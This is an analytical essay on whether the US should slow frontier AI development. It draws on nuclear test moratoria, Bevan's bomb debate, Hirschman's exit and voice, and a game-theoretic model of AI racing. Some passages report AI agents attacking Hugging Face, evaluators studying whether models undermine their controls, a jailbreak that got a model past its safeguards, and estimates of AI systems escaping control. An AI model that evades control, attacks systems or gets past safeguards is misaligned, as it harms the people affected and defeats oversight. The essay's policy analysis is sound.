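Nuclear powers have several times stopped an activity before a rival agreed to do the same. On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States and Britain to join. It had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans went ahead with one they were about to begin. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from October 31, when negotiations on a permanent ban were due to begin. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September, complaining that nobody had followed its example, and tested twice more in early November, after which all three countries stopped.

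Foreign instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere but could miss small ones underground. The moratorium lasted almost three years without a treaty. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it began two days later. It exploded dozens of bombs within about ten weeks, including the largest ever, so it must have prepared while the moratorium was still in force. The US managed an underground test in mid-September but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

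President Kennedy made a narrower offer on June 10, 1963. He said the US would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not either. This was easy to check, because atmospheric tests spread radioactive material that other countries could detect. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet government stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. Eight weeks later the US, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both superpowers kept testing underground for decades. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

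Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, and asked the US to do the same. When the US refused, he extended the halt several times. In 1986 he let American seismologists from a private group install instruments near the main Soviet test site, which made the halt much easier to check. The Reagan administration argued that the US had to keep testing as long as it depended on nuclear weapons for its security. The US carried out more than 20 tests during the Soviet halt, which ended in February 1987. Gorbachev announced another halt in October 1991, and Congress imposed one on the US a year later, about seven years after his first offer.

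On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the US would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and destroy them. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Together the two countries removed thousands of weapons from service. The pledges did not provide for inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises.

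The United States pledged in April 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites in such a test and left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris in orbit. Such tests are easy for other countries to detect because radar picks up the debris. Canada made the same pledge within weeks, and more than 30 countries had joined by the end of 2023. None of them had ever carried out a destructive test. Russia, China and India, the only countries besides the US that had, did not join. Russia and China objected that the pledge still allowed the US to develop and keep anti-satellite weapons.

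### What Osgood's theory explains

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side in a conflict should take a series of small conciliatory steps. It should announce each step in advance, invite the other side to respond in kind, and carry out the step on schedule without waiting for an answer. The steps should be easy to verify, and the next one can be larger if the other side reciprocates. The first side should keep enough military strength to respond if the other side takes advantage of it.

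Kennedy's offer comes closest to what Osgood recommended. It was specific and easy to check, and it left American forces intact. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this period the "Kennedy experiment", because each side answered the other's gestures with its own. But both governments had other reasons to cooperate. They had come close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, and both had just completed large test series.

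The five cases also suggest what Osgood's method can't do.

| Offer | Could the main rivals check it? | What they would have given up | Their response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | Mostly | Planned tests | The US and Britain followed after seven months |
| Atmospheric test halt, 1963 | Yes | Little, since they could test underground | The Soviet Union signed a treaty after eight weeks |
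| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Mostly | Tests of new weapons | The US refused |
| Short-range weapons, 1991 | Partly | Weapons they could do without | The Soviet Union followed after eight days |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Yes | Tests they might want later | Russia and China refused |

The rival's response depended more on what it would have to give up than on how easily it could check the offer. The fastest response came in 1991, when checking was hardest, because the Soviet Union was breaking apart and both governments were worried about losing control of nuclear weapons. Gorbachev's 1985 pause in nuclear testing followed Osgood's advice fairly closely and lasted almost 19 months, but the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing whatever the Soviet Union did. A country in a prisoner's dilemma has the same preference, and better signals don't change it. Osgood's method works when both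 sides would prefer restraint and only distrust keeps them from it.

Five cases can't prove this, especially since the "costs" in the table are partly judgments made in hindsight. All five also come from arms control, and a government can more easily order an army to stop testing than order an industry to slow down. Another country could do something worse than refuse, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly expanded its biological weapons program after the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969.

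Following an American slowdown would be a fairly large sacrifice for China, which would have to give up economic growth and perhaps a chance to catch up. The Soviet Union signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty even though it had far fewer nuclear weapons than the US, but that treaty let it keep building them. China might similarly accept a limit on particularly dangerous capabilities more easily than a limit on AI development in general.

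The countries most likely to join an American slowdown may be the ones whose participation would matter least. Almost all the countries that joined the anti-satellite pledge were American allies or partners that had no anti-satellite missiles to test. Japan or the members of the European Union might agree not to build frontier systems, but they have only a small share of the world's compute.

The US would also need enough time to wait for a response. After a complete stop, it would have to restart within about four months to stay ahead, so a response that took seven months, as in 1958, would come too late. At half speed it could wait much longer, which supports Osgood's advice to start with small steps. But a small step is harder for the other side to notice, which is a serious problem in AI.

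### Could anyone check an AI slowdown?

How much China could see would depend on how the US slowed down.

| Form of slowdown | What China could see from outside | What it would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer new data centers | Construction and electricity use | What companies do with the chips they have |
| A quota on compute for building models | Very little | How companies divide their chips between training and customers |
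| A limit on using new AI for research | Almost nothing | Which models researchers use |
| A release delay | Release dates | Whether companies are still building at full speed |

OpenAI's September pause shows how little outsiders notice, since the public learned only three weeks later that it had ended. Chinese intelligence may have known sooner, but a government can hardly use secret intelligence to justify a costly policy to its industry.

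China could also try to infer a slowdown from the models American companies release, but this would take a long time. A country that ran at 75% of full speed for a year would lose three months of progress, and results differ enough between benchmarks that a loss of that size could easily go unnoticed.

Inspectors would need access to the companies to see what data centers are doing. Katzke and Futerman cite research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspectors who see enough to know that a country is keeping its word may also see things that threaten its security. For example, a Chinese inspector who could confirm what an American cluster was training might also learn how to train the same system.

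Katzke and Futerman cite research finding that arms control agreements work best when military and civilian uses of a technology are easy to tell apart and the technology is not yet built into the economy and the armed forces. General-purpose AI meets neither condition, and they think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence, because nobody depends on it yet and a project to build it would probably look different from ordinary AI development. They suggest keeping any large training clusters away from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the clusters without seeing the military computers.

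That distinction is a problem for pacing in late 2026. American companies train their next models on the same kinds of chips, and sometimes in the same data centers, that serve their customers. If superintelligence came from further improving these models, a project to build it might look much like ordinary development until late in the process.

The US could make a slowdown easier to believe without letting in Chinese inspectors. If Congress passed a law, its text would be public, and courts could punish companies that broke it. Independent auditors could publish whether companies stayed within their quotas without revealing how their models work. Illinois will require third-party audits of frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress. But an audit of safety practices might not measure how much compute a company uses for training. China would have to decide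 whether to trust American auditors, but it could see whether journalists, competitors and former employees contradicted them.

Outsiders would probably find it harder to check whether China's government kept a promise to slow down, because China has fewer independent journalists and courts. The US could watch for new data centers and estimate how many chips Chinese factories make, but it could still miss a secret training run on existing chips. As in 1961, a government could also prepare to resume at full speed while appearing to comply.

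These limits are a reason to start with a small step that the other side can see. The Center for American Progress suggests that both countries publish their research on controlling AI, and thinks the US might share some safety practices even if China did not. China could read the US research and would lose little by publishing its own. But publishing safety research doesn't slow AI development, so it would show whether China is willing to reciprocate, but not whether it would accept slower progress. A temporary limit on new data centers would test that more directly, and satellites could be used to check that both sides complied.

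## Does a country that keeps building have more influence than one that abstains?

The United States would need some influence over Chinese decisions to persuade China to follow a slowdown, or even to exchange safety research. Many people think only a country that builds frontier AI can have such influence, because its engineers understand the technology, its companies decide how the most widely used models behave, and its diplomats have something to trade. In their view, a country that stopped building would be left out of negotiations and have to live with rules that others wrote.

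Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, applies this argument to the United States. It predicts that the political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape the rules for it, and that safety talks with China will go best while the US has a large lead. Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls and less distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company sells frontier models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument is much older than the company.

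### Aneurin Bevan and the British bomb

In 1957 Britain was testing its first hydrogen bombs, and the Labour Party, then in opposition, was debating whether Britain should give them up even if nobody else did. Aneurin Bevan, the party's spokesman on foreign affairs, had once called it "madness" for Britain to explode one. But in *Naked into the conference chamber* (Bevan, 1957), his speech to the party conference in Brighton on October 3, he argued against giving up the bomb alone.

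Time's *Ready for Power* reports that Bevan said he was as strongly against the bomb as ever. He wanted a chance to influence American and Soviet policy, because a war between the two would poison Britain along with everyone else. A foreign secretary with nothing to bargain with could not influence them. Socialist Standard's *Has Bevan Sold the Pass?* quotes him as seeking "the most effective way of getting the damned thing destroyed". He thought Britain needed the bomb to help negotiate its abolition, rather than as a deterrent.

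The writer J. B. Priestley answered Bevan a month later in *Britain and the nuclear bombs* (Priestley, 1957). He accepted that Britain would lose its bargaining power, but thought it had very little to lose. Bevan had warned that small countries would have to run to Washington or Moscow for protection if Britain withdrew. Priestley replied that hardly any of them relied on British protection, and that Britain itself had let part of East Anglia become an American air base. He thought Britain would have more influence as a country that could make hydrogen bombs and had decided not to. His essay helped to start the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament.

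### What the bomb bought in the test-ban talks

Britain kept its weapons, and Bevan was right that they would get it a place in negotiations. When talks on ending nuclear tests opened in Geneva in October 1958, the only participants were the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the three countries that had nuclear weapons.

Britain's weapons program also gave its government useful knowledge about a nuclear test ban. Moore finds in *‘So sophisticated and so barbarous’* that scientists at Britain's weapons laboratory worked to support a ban and did significant research on how to verify one. According to Walker, William Penney, who had led the British bomb project, was convinced that nobody could develop a defense against ballistic missiles without nuclear tests. A government with no weapons scientists would have found it harder to judge what a ban would prevent.

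The bomb's clearest benefit to Britain was help from the US. In July 1958 the two countries agreed to exchange nuclear materials and weapons technology. American law allowed this only with allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons by themselves, and Britain qualified because it had built a bomb.

Evidence that the bomb gave Britain influence over the treaty is harder to find. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan did try to influence it. When the US wanted to test weapons on Christmas Island, a British possession in the Pacific, in late 1961, he used the request to press for another round of disarmament talks. He was trading access to the island, which Britain would have owned with or without the bomb. On March 16, 1963, he sent President Kennedy a 13-page letter, most of it about the test ban. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the letter describes a deadlock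 over the number of inspections to allow each year, with the Soviet Union offering three and the American side asking for seven. Macmillan and Kennedy then wrote jointly to Moscow, which led to the final negotiations that July.

Macmillan wanted a ban on all nuclear tests, but the superpowers ended the deadlock by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. His press secretary still gave him much of the credit for it. Nothing suggests that Soviet leaders gave way on any point because Britain had the bomb. Macmillan's influence was over Kennedy, and it came from their alliance and friendship at least as much as from British nuclear weapons.

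France had also tested a bomb by then, but it stayed away from the negotiations and had no say in the terms. Countries without the bomb did affect the terms. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing in 1954, four years before the Geneva talks began. Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons program in the 1960s and led international work on detecting underground explosions in the 1970s.

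Some historians have suggested that Britain could support arms control only once it had a working hydrogen bomb and American help. Moore doubts this, since his archival research indicates that Britain had always been reluctant to test. *The Search for a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes the apparent paradox that Macmillan pursued both an independent deterrent and a test ban. If the historians are right, building the bomb made Britain more willing to accept a ban, but this would not show that the bomb gave Britain the power to obtain one.

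### Influence over the technology, the rules and the rival

A country might want influence over how AI is designed and tested, over treaties and standards, or over what a rival government does. Building advanced AI helps with each to a different degree.

Builders have the most influence over the technology itself. They choose what a model refuses to do, and they can study models that nobody outside the company has seen. But others don't necessarily copy the leader's safety practices. Anthropic reports that by 2025 only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any results from safety evaluations, and none had published any on chemical, biological or nuclear risks. American companies had been ahead the whole time and had been publishing such results for years.

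A country can also shape the technology while trailing the leader. Kumari cites a report that Chinese open models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in a year when American companies had the best models. Developers who build on a Chinese model inherit many of its makers' choices.

Countries that build frontier AI have something close to a veto over the rules for it, because a treaty would achieve little without them. That makes it easier for them to block a rule than to get one adopted. A leading country may also use its position to keep rules weak, as the Trump administration has mostly done. Kumari is concerned that if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race, other countries will have little say in rules that affect them too.

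The best historical evidence that building gives influence over a rival comes from Europe in the 1980s. In 1979 NATO announced that it would station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe unless the Soviet Union agreed to limit its own. The Soviet Union refused, NATO began to deploy the missiles in 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. In 1987 the two superpowers agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles of that type. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the US 846. Moscow probably would not have accepted those terms if NATO had never built its missiles.

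A larger lead doesn't always bring a better agreement. In 1946, when no other country had the bomb, the US proposed putting nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union declined and tested its own bomb in 1949. The superpowers first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when they were roughly equal. The 1963 test ban treaty is an exception, since the US was far ahead when the Soviet Union signed it. These cases give little support to Anthropic's expectation that China will be easier to deal with if the US is far ahead.

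Leicht and Singer think China may also reconsider its rejection of pacing as its companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. They think the rejection probably reflects China's rivalry with the US more than a permanent position. If so, the US might gain more influence by publishing what went wrong in American models than by getting further ahead. American companies have already built the dangerous models needed to learn this.

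### Why the ability to leave matters

NATO's missiles had an effect partly because NATO was willing to do without them. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman explained why this kind of willingness matters. People unhappy with an organization can leave it (*exit*) or stay and try to change it (*voice*). The threat of exit makes voice more effective because the organization has a reason to listen to someone it might lose.

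A simple formula shows when the threat works. Let *V* be the value of a participant's contribution to the others, and *r* the share of it that they could replace if the participant left. Let *p* be the chance that the participant would leave if the others refused its request, assuming that it would otherwise stay. Then

largest concession worth making = *p* × *V* × (1 − *r*).

If *V* is 10, *r* is 0.2 and *p* is 0.5, the others should be willing to give up as much as 4 to keep the participant. If everyone knows the participant will never leave, *p* is zero and the others have no reason to give up anything. The same is true if they can replace it completely, which helps explain why the Pentagon could let Anthropic go.

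The same reasoning applies to an offer to stop building. China would give something in return for an American slowdown only if it believed that the US might really slow down and that others would not replace what the US gave up. Others would probably replace little of it in the next few years, so an American offer could be worth a lot. But officials who say that the US cannot pause are telling Beijing that *p* is zero, so they may be building a strong bargaining position and then declining to use it.

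Hirschman also described officials in the Johnson administration who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues let them state their doubts in meetings, came to expect those doubts, and discounted them. The officials could tell themselves that they were having an influence, which gave them a comfortable reason to stay.

Leaving has its own problems. If leaving is too easy, the most demanding members go first and nobody who cares is left to complain. And someone who leaves an organization that causes pollution or war still suffers from them, as in Bevan's point that nuclear war would poison Britain either way. Similarly, a country that stopped building AI would be just as exposed to other countries' systems, so it would still have reason to want influence, even if it had less.

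### Countries that had influence without building

Several countries have shaped a dangerous technology without building it, as Ireland did with nuclear weapons. In 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed a United Nations resolution to stop them from spreading, then withdrew it after many countries abstained. In 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution that asked nuclear powers not to hand over their weapons and other countries not to acquire any. Both requests became the first two articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. But the superpowers wrote most of the final text and kept their own weapons, and the treaty requires them only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. Ireland succeeded where the superpowers already had a reason to agree, since neither wanted more nuclear rivals.

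Canada achieved a treaty that the main military powers did not want. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines. The US stayed out after the other countries refused its request for an exception for Korea. In December 1997, 122 countries signed, and members have since destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. But Russia and China also stayed out. Russia has used mines heavily in Ukraine, the US sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and five European countries that border Russia have since left the treaty. The treaty is strict, but the countries it binds are the ones least likely to break it. A treaty against frontier AI without the US or China would have the same weakness.

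The Netherlands has influence because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. The Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019, which has probably slowed Chinese AI more than any treaty has. But the Dutch acted after heavy American pressure and largely carried out a policy that Washington had chosen. Their control over the machines has not given them any obvious say in how American companies design or test AI.

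The European Union's influence comes from control over access to its market. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that offer the most powerful models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, wherever the companies are based. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code for meeting these requirements, while Meta refused. The law mainly applies to models on the European market. A company could keep a dangerous model for its own research or release it elsewhere first, so the EU has least influence over the unreleased models that most worry Amodei.

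Britain has tried to gain influence through expertise. In 2023 it set up a government institute, now called the AI Security Institute, and hired researchers from leading AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have let the institute test models before release and have fixed weaknesses it found, but it depends on the companies' cooperation and can't stop a release. Britain is an imperfect example of a country that abstains, because Google DeepMind, though American-owned, has its headquarters in London.

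None of these countries made a major power give up something it badly wanted. They had the most influence when they controlled something the builders needed, such as machines or customers, or proposed a rule the builders could already accept. A United States that stopped building would have much more leverage than any of them. It designs most of the chips, has a larger market for AI than any European country, and employs many of the people who know how frontier models work.

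### Anthropic's reason for building

Anthropic applies Bevan's argument to a company. Its founders thought AI could be very dangerous and decided to build it anyway, partly so that they could influence how others build it. Amodei calls the strategy a "Race to the Top". Anthropic tries to show that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, so that competition for employees and customers pushes rivals to adopt them. Amodei says the strategy does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

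He describes how this works in hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He thinks the strategy works better for a company in the lead but still works to some extent for others. He also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field".

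Anthropic's best evidence is its first Responsible Scaling Policy. In a statement about the 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic called it the first policy of its kind and said that more than 16 companies had since committed to safety plans. But Britain and South Korea had obtained commitments from 16 companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. One came from the Chinese developer Zhipu, which had not published such a plan when it had only the example of American companies to follow. Anthropic supplied the model for these plans, and the governments of two countries without a leading AI company persuaded others to sign up. Nobody knows how many companies would have committed without Anthropic's example or without the two governments' efforts.

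Anthropic has also tried to influence legislation. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company backed AI transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei has since called for mandatory testing by outside experts and a government agency that could block dangerous models. Opponents find it harder to call a rule unworkable when a company that would have to obey it says it can. Being a builder gives a company this advantage, though lawmakers had other reasons to pass the bills.

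Critics answer that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its caution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic encourages others to race toward both superintelligence and better safety practices. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's own practices are far from adequate. He likes the hiring story but suspects that some candidates mention a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. His earlier essay *On The Adolescence of Technology* criticized Amodei for saying he is committed to racing because others will go ahead regardless.

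If Anthropic's example changes how rivals handle safety, as the company claims, its new models probably also change how fast rivals move, since competitors who pay close attention to its safety policies are unlikely to ignore its products. Chinese companies have also collected many millions of Claude's answers to train their own models, so Anthropic has sped up some of the developers it most wants to stay ahead of.

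Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI still started a much faster race when it released ChatGPT that November. This supports the view that one company's restraint achieves little, but it is a single case involving a small company that few people outside the field had heard of.

Whether Anthropic has made the world safer depends on how much rivals reduced the risk by copying its practices and how much the added competition increased it, and nobody has measured either. Suppose the copied practices lowered the chance of a disaster from 10% to 9%, but the competition brought dangerous models forward by six months. If each lost month of preparation raises the chance by 0.1 percentage points, the result is 9.6% and Anthropic has helped, but at 0.2 points per month the result is 10.2% and it has done harm. Amodei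 writes that Anthropic's record validates its strategy, but he compares the record with his goals rather than with an estimate of what would have happened without Anthropic.

### The promise that OpenAI matched

The events of autumn 2026 offer a better test, because Anthropic made a specific promise and another company quickly copied it. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, similar to what employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Leicht and Singer call such evaluators the most obvious way to check whether companies are keeping to an agreed slowdown.

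Sam Altman promised within a day that OpenAI would do the same. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that his promise matched the first step of Amodei's plan but did not endorse all of it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman said OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, so he may have been ready to do something similar. But the timing and details of his promise make it very likely that he was responding to Amodei.

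Both companies then found the promise hard to keep. They had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In October, Anthropic gave up much of the control it had sought over METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team will study whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods meant to control them.

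| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models and data needed for its study |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal messages on Slack, among other things |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI removes confidential information first |
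| Right to describe limits | METR can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo can explain the conditions of its work |

OpenAI's program falls well short of what Altman promised. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, as saying that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the program and its choice of partners but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's commitment.

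OpenAI also had other reasons to let evaluators in. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and California sued the company around the time it announced the program. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the evaluations to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it had accepted independent assessments. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's September promise.

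So Anthropic fairly clearly influenced what OpenAI promised, but its effect on what OpenAI did is uncertain and probably smaller. Outside campaigners could not have set this example, because they had no models to open to evaluators. But Anthropic did not need to develop AI at full speed to set it, since a company with a competitive model could have made the same promise while training its next one more slowly.

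### What a leader that slows would keep

The argument that a country has more influence if it keeps building is strongest when the alternative is giving up the technology altogether. But most slowdown proposals would have the US keep its researchers, chips and existing models. It would still be able to build the most dangerous systems but would choose not to for the time being, which is closer to the position Priestley wanted for Britain than to the one Bevan feared.

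The nuclear test-ban talks suggest that a country can stop testing for a while and keep its place in the negotiations. The talks continued throughout the moratorium that began in 1958, and nobody suggested that Britain should leave because it had stopped testing. But Britain's existing bombs worked as well in 1961 as they had in 1958, whereas a frontier AI model is usually out of date within a year. A pause in AI development would therefore reduce a country's influence in a way that a pause in nuclear testing did not.

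If the US slowed down, it would lose some kinds of influence sooner than others. American knowledge of the newest models would fade first. If the US stopped completely, American researchers might within about a year know only what Chinese companies let them know about the best models, though a modest slowdown would delay this much longer. American influence over how people use AI would last longer, because US companies would go on serving their customers. US control over chips does not depend on how fast its companies train models, and would last as long as the export controls worked and China could not make enough chips of its own.

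A slower United States could also offer to stay slow and threaten to speed up, and China could believe both because it would have seen the US do each. The US lacks this leverage now. An unconditional and permanent slowdown would give it up, because China would benefit whatever it did. Kennedy's 1963 offer avoided this problem because it was conditional. The US could similarly slow down for six months and announce in advance what China would have to do for the slowdown to continue.

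## If a system will be built anyway, does it matter who builds it?

Suppose China rejected such an offer, and its companies built every system that American companies gave up, so that the replacement rate was 1. The evidence suggests they couldn't do this for several years. But a slowdown would still matter even with complete replacement, because the Chinese systems might arrive later, have different safeguards and be subject to a different government. How much these differences matter depends on whether people fear that nobody can control the systems, that their owners will abuse them, or that their developers will be careless because they are in a hurry.

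### If nobody can control the system

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state their view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a podcast episode that September, Bateman and Soares (2025) discuss Soares's argument that superintelligent AI could kill everyone within our lifetimes, and his call for the US, China and other countries to stop it together. If he is right, an American superintelligence would be as deadly as a Chinese one, and a slowdown that only changed who built it would achieve nothing. If the slowdown also delayed the system by seven months, people would have that much longer to find a way to control it or agree on a ban.

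The number of systems also matters if each one might escape control but isn't certain to. If each has an independent 10% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 10% with one system, 19% with two and 41% with five. If the first system is certain to kill everyone, the number of later systems makes no difference, and only the date of the first one matters.

*Book Review*, a post about the book on the forum LessWrong, reaches the slightly weaker conclusion that "If anyone builds it, everyone (probably) dies", at least under conditions similar to today's. If that outcome is only probable, who builds the system could still matter, since one developer might be more careful than another or more willing to stop.

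Another LessWrong post, *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, considers whether the Chinese government might be the safer builder in this respect. It might be, because the Communist Party fears losing power to a rogue AI and has put other goals ahead of fast AI development, for example by publicizing court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI. But the post also cites Chernobyl as a reason for doubt. An official who found a problem might hide it to avoid trouble, and the state would probably punish an employee who warned the public. The author still instinctively prefers an American lead, though the case for China weakened that preference.

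### If the danger is what the owner does with it

Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. In the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. The Chinese state uses its country's models to break into critical infrastructure around the world, and cheap Chinese AI spreads through poorer countries. In the better scenario, China takes until 2029 or 2030 to match the newest American models of 2028.

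Anthropic uses Claude Mythos Preview as an example of why being first matters. With access to the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used similar flaws to attack American systems before anyone fixed them. For people who worry mainly about such attacks, a slowdown does harm if other countries build all the systems it prevents at home, and a delay of a few months hardly makes up for that harm.

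Who builds a system can also affect how other people use it. Anthropic cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. A Chinese replacement might therefore help more criminals even if the Chinese government never misused it. This difference could shrink if Chinese companies improved their safeguards and stopped publishing their models' weights.

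Some people distrust any single controller, including the US government. A commenter on the LessWrong post about China doubts that American control of a very powerful AI would be democratic, because whoever was in office could use it to stay there. Presidents, like party leaders, have usually sought power for most of their careers, the commenter argues. The post's author imagines the US using AI to impose financial sanctions automatically on people whose opinions the government disliked.

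On this view, whether anyone can check the government that controls the AI matters more than which government it is. A slowdown that left China alone at the frontier would be dangerous, but so would a race that left the US alone there. Several controllers might restrain one another, although each additional one could also misuse its system.

### If the danger is haste

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how competition affects developers' precautions. In the game, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability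 1 − *s*.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

In this game, some team always wins the race, so if one drops out, another builds the AI in its place. Replacement is complete in that sense, but the risk of disaster still depends on how many teams are racing.

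The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all of them choose the same *s*, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now less safe, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

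*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If the result is above 1, every team chooses complete safety. More teams or more enmity means fewer precautions. A larger *μ* means more precautions, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by taking risks. Putting *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
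|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when taking a risk would help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival also takes fewer precautions. Halving the enmity in the five-team race lowers the risk to 20% with no information, 44% with private information and 45% with public information.

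Extra teams can also make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The result for public information bears most directly on a slowdown. If the leader is ahead in capability by *Δ* and chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth less than *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity. The runner-up will therefore stay behind as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*. At maximum enmity, the leader can slow down for safety by its lead, which matches Amodei's limit. At half that enmity, it can slow down by twice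 its lead, because its rival would rather let it win than run a greater risk of disaster.

How a country slows down makes a large difference. If one of two teams drops out, the other has nobody to beat and can take full precautions. But if the leader slows down without using the time for safety, it only reduces its own capability. That brings the two teams closer together, and whichever one wins will have taken fewer precautions. Anthropic warns that governments in a close race might also avoid regulating AI for fear of falling behind.

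Rivals can also reduce enmity by agreeing to share the gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the game to include a promise by developers to give away a large part of any enormous profits. But such a promise covers only money, so it would do little to reassure a government that feared its rival's army.

Armstrong and colleagues assume, perhaps wrongly, that each team chooses its precautions once, that complete safety is available to anyone willing to go slowly enough, and that the first AI decides everything. People who think nobody knows how to control superintelligence would reject the second assumption, because on their view a lone developer with plenty of time could still cause a disaster. Anthropic disagrees with the third, and thinks the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Roussel and colleagues make the winner uncertain, so a team with a small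 lead may still lose.

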